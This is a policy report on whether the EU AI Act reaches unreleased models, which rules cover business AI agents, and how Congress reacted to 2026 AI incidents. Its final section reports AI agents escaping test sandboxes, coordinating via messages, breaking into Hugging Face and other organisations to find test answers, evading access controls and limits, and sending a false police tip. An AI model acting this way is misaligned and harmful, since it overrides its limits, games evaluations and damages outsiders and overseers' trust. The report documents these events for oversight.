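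The test of purpose seems sound, and Kwon and Casper also think that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify as scientific research. The test of scale is much weaker, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and is clearly used for science. The EU's data protection regulation also has a broad definition of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded work. Even the test of purpose can fail, because a discovery about how models learn, made with no product in mind, can soon become the basis of a commercial chatbot.

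### The argument against coverage

The simplest objection to applying the Act to unreleased models is that Article 2(1)(a) uses the phrase "putting into service" for systems but not for general-purpose models in the same sentence, and lawyers usually assume that such a difference is deliberate. Article 3(63) supports the same reading, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

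Recital 97 can fill the gap only if a recital has enough legal force to do so. Pistillo rejects a broad research exemption in another recital, 109, because a recital can't override the articles. An opponent can use the same argument against step 2. The best reply is that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means in Article 2(1)(a) and doesn't add a trigger to it. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that recitals can help interpret a rule.

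The most serious objection is in Recital 97 itself, which also provides that the duties on models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exception only in a footnote, but it addresses internal use more directly than anything else in the Act.

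The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, takes a position between the two sides. Its July 2025 guidelines list using a model for internal processes as one way of placing it on the market. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this applies if the processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affect people's rights in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

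Whether the Act covers an unreleased model therefore depends heavily on the word "essential". If the code and data that Anthropic's staff produced with the unreleased Model 2 go into products such as Claude, it is hard to call the work inessential. Anthropic could answer that its engineers or an older model could have done the same work, so Model 2 itself was not essential. A model used only for research with no link to any product would probably fall outside the Commission's test. The case for coverage gets stronger as a company automates more of its product development.

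"In the Union" is the other untested phrase, and perhaps the easier one to exploit. If an American company blocks its European staff from using an unreleased model, the own-use argument mostly no longer applies. The Act could still apply through the rule on output, or through the argument that processes essential to products on sale in Europe count wherever they happen, but neither is safe to rely on.

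The first of the three steps in the main argument is the strongest, because the words "own use" are in an article and not just a recital. The second is plausible but depends on a recital that also contains an exemption. The third follows only if that exemption does not apply.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies that accept they are covered can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Uuk reports that more than twenty providers have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The code can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover.

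For covered models, the chapter on safety and security requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. A company may continue developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by a standard it sets itself. Unlike SB 53, the chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

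These duties matter most for a model that a company uses internally before releasing it. OpenAI, for instance, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it publicly. Under the code, a signatory would have to manage such a model's risks during those months too.

The Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, is the most detailed document under the code. It must describe how people have used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A report on a released model could therefore give the AI Office its first hint of an unreleased one. For example, if Anthropic had planned to improve Mythos 5 with Model 2, the report on Mythos 5 should have mentioned the use of another model, at least in general terms.

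The code requires a Model Report when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for models that stay inside a company, European regulators mainly get a framework describing the company's general procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. That is probably what companies will send, but they may be required to send more. If Recital 97 treats a model in internal use as placed on the market, the code seems to require a Model Report for that model too.

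### What the AI Office would know about an unreleased model

| Source of information | Model that the company will release | Model that the company never releases |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that training has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations | Due within two weeks | Unclear |
| The company's safety framework | Yes | Yes, if the company has other covered models |
| Detailed Model Report | Yes, when the company places the model on the market | Only if internal use counts as placing on the market |
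| Serious incident reports | Yes, including incidents before release | Yes, if the Act covers the model |
| Replies to the AI Office's requests | Yes | Probably, if the AI Office knows what to ask about |
| Tips from staff | Yes | Yes |

The first row is unclear because the Commission describes the duty in two ways in its FAQ. In one passage, providers must notify the Commission when they are "developing a model with systemic risk". In another, the duty applies to models "to be placed on the EU market". Under the second description, Anthropic would not have had to mention Model 2 while it had no plans to release it.

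The EU gets less routine information than California, because the Code of Practice has no equivalent to SB 53's regular summaries on internal use. But the EU has more power to investigate. Its AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model, evaluate it and order changes, though these powers are of little use if the office doesn't know the model exists.

The July hack of Hugging Face, for example, seems to fit the code's categories of serious incident, which include serious cybersecurity breaches, better than it fitted California's definition. Yet Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

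### Enforcement since August 2026

The hack became public days before the Commission gained those powers. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

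The AI Office is small for the job. Uuk says it had more than 125 employees in July, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best chance of hearing about a model that a company has not disclosed.

On August 24 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Such requests are a way around the circular problem that Kwon and Casper identified, because the AI Office could ask every provider to list the models that its employees use but the public can't.

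The Commission took a sharper tone in September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that AI providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. This matters because availability in the EU could decide whether the Act applies.

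By then OpenAI had published a technical report on the hack, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) used this finding to warn companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house. But this model would be an awkward test case, because OpenAI could call it a research model under Article 2(6), or argue that it was still testing the model and that Article 2(8) therefore protected it. The Commission would have a much better case with a coding agent that staff use every day.

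The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, kept August 2 as the start of enforcement against general-purpose models. The duty on chatbots to tell people that they are talking to AI also began that day, as scheduled. The law postponed the rules for most high-risk uses, such as making sensitive decisions, to December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*), and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

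### How ChatGPT changed the Act

The Commission's original proposal for the Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated uses of AI, an approach poorly suited to a model that thousands of different products might share. By Uuk's account of the drafting, this began to change before the release of ChatGPT, which is often credited with the change. The Future of Life Institute (the advocacy group where Uuk works) and others pointed out the gap in August 2021. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations among member states, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment, and France developed the idea in 2022. By late 2022 the member states had agreed on some duties for providers of general-purpose systems. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can have had little to do with that agreement.

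ChatGPT made the issue more urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate, tiered rules for the models underlying such products. The final deal that December set basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk. Uuk helped shape these provisions and has an obvious interest in showing that the EU saw the problem early, but the dates of the official positions support the account.

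The Parliament responded to ChatGPT with rules for the models behind it, which is good evidence against the simple version of the claim that popular chatbots draw lawmakers' attention away from frontier models. Timing partly explains this response, since the EU was already negotiating an AI bill and had a half-finished plan for general-purpose models. A legislature starting from nothing might have written a law about chatbots instead.

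A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. The attention that ChatGPT attracted went to models behind products, and several of the resulting duties, such as giving information to companies that build on a model, make sense only if somebody outside the developer uses it. But the phrase "placing on the market" may simply be a habit of EU drafting rather than a sign that lawmakers thought only of released products, because product safety law had relied on it long before ChatGPT. The drafters also considered internal use, since Recital 97 deals with it directly and exempts part of it. In 2023 that exemption probably looked like a sensible way to spare companies that built models for their own office work.

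## Which rules reach AI agents that businesses run out of public view?

Most AI rules for businesses apply when a system helps make a decision about a person, such as whether to offer a job or a loan. They don't cover an agent that pays a company's bills or edits its files. At banks, supervision covers what such an agent does, but in April 2026 US regulators left agents out of their main guidance on the subject. Contract and liability law cover many of the remaining losses.

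### What business agents do

Businesses use agents to fix software, update customer records, match payments to invoices and order supplies. Staufer, Feng and colleagues point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, that an agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually causes harm only when a person acts on its answer. For example, an agent with access to a shop's accounts could send 500 wrong refunds overnight.

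Many business agents can start work without a user's request. Six of the 30 products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit, can do so when an email arrives or a database entry changes, and can finish without human involvement. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, requires users to approve its agents' actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

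The people an agent affects may never learn that it exists. If an agent suspends a supplier's account, the supplier gets the same email a clerk would have sent.

### How many businesses use them

*The state of AI in 2026*, published by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports on a survey of 1,719 people conducted between May 4 and June 8. It defines agents as AI systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. At organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure was 22%, about the same as a year earlier.

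No single use is very common yet. In the same survey, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

These are shares of survey respondents, not of all companies, and McKinsey sells advice on AI. Official surveys give lower figures, but they measure the use of AI in general, not agents specifically. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. But the Federal Reserve (2026) cites another survey in which the employment-weighted figure was 78%, so the choice of survey matters more than the weighting. It is safe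 to say that many large companies run agents, but not that most companies do.

### Rules about decisions on people

The EU AI Act calls a business that uses an AI system a deployer. The Act's main duties for deployers apply to high-risk systems, such as software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Under Article 26, a deployer of such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

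None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Nearly all the listed uses involve judging or deciding something about a person. The main exception is critical infrastructure, where an agent that keeps a water supply running safely could be high-risk without making decisions about people. Matching payments to invoices is not on the list, so the high-risk duties won't apply to an agent that does this, even after 2027.

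Colorado's new AI law has a similar trigger. It replaces a broad 2024 law on high-risk AI that the state repealed before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software uses personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's access to education, work, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services, or about the terms they get. A business that uses such software must:

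- tell the person beforehand
- explain the software's role within 30 days if the decision goes against them
- let them correct wrong data
- offer a review by a human, as far as this is "commercially reasonable"

If an agent that sorts job applications for a Denver company rejects one, the applicant has these rights even without having seen or spoken to the agent. The law doesn't apply if the same agent deletes the company's sales records. It also excludes routine workflow management and fraud-prevention technologies, so an agent that freezes someone's bank account on suspicion of fraud may be exempt too.

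Enforcement will probably be light. The law can be enforced only by the attorney general, who must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. The privacy group EPIC objects that individuals can't sue and that many industries likely to use such software are exempt.

Employment and privacy rules mostly apply when software is used to make decisions about people. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of software that screens people for jobs or promotion. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Exposure of personal data can also trigger privacy law, even if the agent makes no decisions about people.

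These laws suggest that lawmakers also notice AI that the public can't see. Job applicants can't see the software that ranks them, yet the EU and Colorado both passed laws about it in 2024, before any state had a companion chatbot law. Lawmakers seem to care more about whether a system has identifiable victims than about whether the public can see it.

In 2026, however, rules on visible AI fared better than rules on AI the public doesn't see. The EU's rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI began on time, while Colorado narrowed its law and the EU delayed its high-risk duties by 16 months. Visibility and cost may both have contributed, since displaying "I am an AI" is much cheaper than keeping logs and employing trained supervisors.

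### Banks and securities firms

Bank examiners can look into anything that might make a bank unsafe, whether or not it involves a customer, so bank supervision is one of the few kinds of regulation that can cover an AI agent's actions themselves.

But US regulators have been slow to say what they expect. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined two other federal agencies in replacing their 2011 guidance on the mathematical models that banks rely on, such as credit scores. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agents from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers.

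The guidance still expects a bank's own risk management to determine the controls on excluded tools. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI, quotes this expectation from the sentence after the exclusion. The OCC was also encouraging about agents, saying in a report quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2026) that banks may consider expanding agents' use "for material financial decisions".

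In June, regulators were "not yet being prescriptive", according to The Financial Express. By October, three US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026).

State regulators have published more. They supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group issued questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners can use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general also want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach to agents (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

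Securities rules likewise apply to the firm rather than the technology. Brokers with direct access to US stock exchanges must have risk controls on their orders, whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent places them. In August 2012 faulty trading software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million the next year for inadequate controls, relying on this general requirement rather than a law specific to faulty trading software.

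### Standards for agents

The US government's most direct work on agents is voluntary. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* to help agents work securely on behalf of their users and with one another. The initiative relies on industry-led standards and open protocols, which are shared technical rules that any company can use. NIST also asked for comments on how to secure agents and establish their identity, with deadlines in March and April.

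These standards cover what an agent does, whether or not it deals with consumers or makes decisions about people. They therefore fit business agents better than the laws of Colorado or the EU do, but they are voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury expects that the standards could come to influence purchasing requirements and supervisors' actions, so a bank might eventually have to explain why its agents don't meet them.

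### What developers disclose

Agent developers publish little about safety when no law requires it. Staufer and colleagues looked for information that was public as of December 31, 2025, on 45 points about each of the 30 agents they studied. Eight of these points concerned safety, such as test results and known incidents. The researchers found nothing for 135 (56%) of the 240 safety entries.

| Type of agent | Products | Safety entries with no public information |
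|---|---|---|
| Chat applications that can use tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI by default. Business platforms generally leave this disclosure to their customers. The researchers found no documented way to stop four of the agents, three of them business products.

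The table seems to support the idea that less visible products get less scrutiny, but chat products and business platforms also tend to come from different kinds of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make several of the chat products and already publish long safety documents about their models. Ordinary software companies make many of the business platforms, and they treat safety mainly as data security and compliance.

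An agent with a blank entry may still have been tested. A large customer, unlike a consumer, can ask for test results under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The index probably makes business agents look more transparent than they are. It leaves out products built for a single field, such as accounting agents, and anything a company builds for its own use. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

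### A payment error that no consumer sees

A hypothetical privately owned wholesaler has offices in Denver and Dublin. Every night its agent compares invoices with bank records and pays whatever is due. One day the bank changes the format of its payment references, and the agent misidentifies 300 paid invoices as unpaid and pays them again, at a cost of $1.8 million. The finance team notices at the end of the month. Most suppliers return the money, but one has gone bankrupt, and the wholesaler loses $400,000.

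| Rule | Trigger | Who must be told about the error |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Contact with a consumer | Nobody, because business tools are exempt |
| EU high-risk duties | Mostly a decision about a person | Nobody, even after December 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | A decision about a person | Nobody |
| Employment and privacy rules | A decision about a person, or exposure of personal data | Nobody |
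| Bank supervision | The bank's operations, including what its agents do | Nobody, because the wholesaler is not a bank |
| Securities rules | A listed company's accounts, or a broker's trading | Nobody, because the wholesaler is neither |
| NIST's standards | The agent's actions | Nobody, because they are voluntary |

State frontier laws don't help either, since the loss is nowhere near their threshold of $1 billion.

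The wholesaler will tell its suppliers, because it wants the money back. It will tell its insurer if it makes a claim, and its accountants will need to know. But it doesn't have to inform any AI regulator, and the suppliers may never learn that an agent was responsible.

A much smaller error could create more duties. If the agent had misread timesheets and cut each warehouse worker's pay by $200, Colorado's law would probably require the company to explain the cut within 30 days, although the company might argue that a mistake doesn't count as a decision. If the agent had emailed the Dublin workers' bank details to a supplier, the company would usually have to tell the Irish data protection authority within 72 hours.

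If the company were a bank, it would have to notify its regulator of a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). A double payment probably wouldn't count as a serious breach if the bank's systems otherwise worked normally. A listed company would have to tell investors about an error large enough to matter to its accounts, but a $400,000 error seldom is.

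### Do contracts and existing law cover the gap?

The wholesaler has nobody to notify, and that may be fine. It lost its own money, knows about the loss, and can fix the agent, replace it or make a claim against the vendor. A duty to inform the state would create paperwork without protecting anyone in particular. Businesses have long made payment errors through clerks and spreadsheets, and legislatures have not needed a special statute for those errors.

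Existing law also covers much of the harm to others. Colorado's law leaves product liability and other remedies in place, and makes clear that a business can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming its software. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to ensure that banks' AI systems operate safely. The Knight Capital case supports this view, because a rule about brokers' controls worked without mentioning AI.

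Liability works less well when it is unclear who caused the loss. Staufer and colleagues describe a business agent as a joint product of the software vendor and its customer. The vendor can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model, which often comes from a third company. If the wholesaler sued, the vendor could blame the customer's settings, and the customer could blame the model.

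Insurance may not cover the loss either. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that standard policies leave significant gaps for AI. It also found that US lawsuits over generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is large partly because there was little generative AI to sue over in 2021, and the increase might just mean that liability law is working.

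People who don't know that an agent harmed them can't use any of these remedies. Suppose the wholesaler's agent mistakes a reliable supplier for a bankrupt company with a similar name and stops ordering from the supplier. The supplier has no reason to suspect a software error. If the supplier is a company rather than a person, Colorado's law gives it no right to an explanation.

Contracts also deal poorly with failures that many companies share. Almost all the agents in the index rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If an update caused one of these models to misread payment references, thousands of firms could make the same mistake on the same night. Each firm would see its own loss, but no authority would receive the reports that could show the pattern.

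Bank regulators are the most likely to notice such a pattern, and some of the people who spoke to Anand and colleagues feared that rogue agents could undermine financial stability. But examiners may have less room to act than Harker suggests. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

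Few statutes address business agents, but that is weak evidence of neglect because existing law already deals with most ordinary errors. The main gap is information about errors that affect outsiders or many firms at once. Requiring agent vendors and large users to report such errors confidentially would provide much of that information without new rules on how businesses may use agents.

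## Did the incidents of 2026 turn lawmakers towards what happens inside AI companies?

The incidents of 2026 drew Congress's attention to what happens inside AI companies, though more to how companies test their models than to how staff use them for work. From July onwards, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into outsiders' computers. Members of Congress responded with bills, an investigation and a closed briefing. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

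These months are the best available test of whether lawmakers neglect AI companies' internal activities because they can't see them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at cyberattacks. The test had 898 tasks. In each one, an AI agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Each agent was supposed to work in a sealed environment with no internet access and no contact with agents on other tasks.

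Instead, the agents got onto the internet, left messages for one another and looked for the answers. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers, and broke into its systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks in the agents' messages were among the 198 that no model had solved. The agents also attacked OpenAI and gained full control of a group of its research computers.

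In late May, while OpenAI was training new research models, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public learned nothing until July 16, when Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI realized it was involved on July 20 and disclosed its role the next day.

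The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and a research model, which caused most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) first called the research model a "pre-release model", but explained a week later that it had never intended to release it.

### What other companies disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on July 23. It found that Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups into three incidents. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

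In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and took a harsher view of the first three. In July it had blamed them mainly on the faulty set-up. After further analysis, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

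Anthropic's next report, on October 9, was the first of these disclosures to include internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a fee or an access control to reach data
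- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web tool

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

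| Disclosed | Model | Released by then? | Testing or real work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Testing |
| July 21, by OpenAI | Research model | No, and never meant to be | Training, then testing |
| July 30, by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Testing |
| July 30, by Anthropic | Research model | No, and no plans to | Testing |
| August 4, by the UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5 | Yes | Testing by a government body |
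| September 9, by Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Only the finished model | Testing |
| October 9, by Anthropic | Claude models, including Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, yes | Both |

### Testing is not internal use

The break-ins happened while the companies were testing how well their models could attack computers. For these tests, the companies had removed some of the usual safeguards and told the models to attack something. No model was doing real work for its developer at the time, so none of the break-ins counts as internal use. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody is asking it to carry out a cyberattack. A legislator who read about Hugging Face therefore learned little about what happens when an engineer asks an unreleased model to write training code.

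But the incidents are some evidence about internal use. OpenAI's agents first broke out of their restrictions during training, before the cyberattack tests began, and they later took over computers that OpenAI used for research. Anthropic also saw a connection. It explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that after the July incidents it extended its monitoring to most of its staff's use of frontier AI agents. It had already decided in April that this use had outgrown traditional ways of controlling access and watching for problems.

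### The response in Congress

The first bills came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. A company that ignored the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

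The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, followed the same day. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

Much more happened in the second week of September, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes four responses that had become public by September 10:

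- Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive.
- Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with answers due by October 1. Hawley called the test "reckless" and planned a subcommittee investigation.
- Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to a closed briefing the following week. The speakers were to include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the attack.
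- House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI, with the power to issue subpoenas, in case they won the House in November. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader, was reportedly open to the idea.

Subpoenas would matter a great deal for AI companies' internal use of their models, because Congress could then demand records the companies would rather keep private. But a new committee would take work away from existing ones, and LaCasse expected the Democrats on those committees to be hard to persuade.

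This activity soon met resistance from party leaders. On September 14 President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that AI companies could regulate themselves. Several Republican senators told reporters that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that day (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

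On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a simpler kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Under his bill, the companies would control the switch. He thought anything more ambitious "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and unlikely in the weeks after them, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

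*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. One of them would require frontier developers to report incidents and submit to outside audits. By contrast, the House passed the KIDS Act, which includes rules on chatbots and minors, in June.

The White House also responded, despite the president's remarks. Trump signed voluntary commitments with leading AI companies at the end of September. IANS links Anthropic's October report to a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

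Congress remained interested after the midterms. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described members' plans for the new Congress that meets in January.

### Federal activity before and after July

Nobody has published a monthly count of federal bills, hearings or news stories that separates AI companies' internal activities from other AI subjects. The best-known measures still give a rough idea of the change.

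| | Before July 21, 2026 | July 21 to mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bills on frontier models | Hawley and Blumenthal's federal testing bill (2025); the Great American AI Act | The AI Kill Switch Act; the FRONTIER Act; Kennedy's attempt to pass a kill switch bill |
| Bills in preparation | | Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's safety bill; Sanders's ban on superintelligence |
| Inquiries and briefings | Senate hearing on chatbots and children (September 2025) | Hawley's inquiry to OpenAI; Sanders's closed briefing |

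The proposals became more numerous and more drastic. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill was about testing advanced AI. After July, members of Congress proposed emergency shutdowns, and Sanders planned a bill to stop companies from developing superintelligence.

Chatbots no longer dominated the agenda in Congress the way they did in the states. Congress had about eight chatbot bills by the end of June and at least four bills on frontier models by mid-September: Hawley and Blumenthal's, the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and Kennedy's. The ratio was at most two to one, compared with perhaps 13 or 25 to one in the states. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) puts the number of AI bills in Congress in the dozens, so both federal counts are incomplete. But even with a few more chatbot bills, the gap would be much smaller than in the states.

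A count of hearings would include the September 2025 hearing on chatbots but not Sanders's closed briefing, even if the briefing changed more votes.

News coverage of Congress and AI seems to have peaked in September rather than July. At least five national outlets asked between September 14 and 16 whether Congress would act on AI. One of these stories, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026), found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but had no quick way to do it. A proper count might show that stories about the attack itself peaked earlier.

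The states' response will be a better test, but it has hardly begun, because most state legislatures had adjourned before Hugging Face announced the attack. If publicity leads to frontier bills, as the wave of stories in 2025 may have led to chatbot bills, states should introduce many more in January 2027 than the roughly five to ten they introduced in 2026. If they introduce about the same number, publicity alone is probably not enough to make states act.

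### Did visibility cause the response?

Publicity clearly affected when lawmakers responded. Claude's first known break-in happened in January and others followed from April, but legislators couldn't respond until Anthropic found them and told the public. Once lawmakers knew, they did respond, even though nobody had died, no child was involved, and the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack had never been on sale. A subject evidently doesn't have to concern a consumer product to get the attention of Congress.

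Lawmakers' attention to what happens inside AI companies may still depend on a victim or a person with a story, as in the chatbot lawsuits. Hawley's inquiry was about the attack on Hugging Face, a well-known company that described the attack in its own words. Anthropic did not name the organisations that Claude broke into. Coxon was not a victim, but a researcher who gives up a job to warn of extinction is much easier to write about than a risk assessment.

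The Senate talks fit the theory of focusing events less well, because the main reason for them was reportedly Coxon's resignation, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. Coxon warned about self-improving AI, which had not caused any visible harm. The attack may have made that warning easier to believe, but an insider's disclosure seems to have been enough to get three senators to negotiate.

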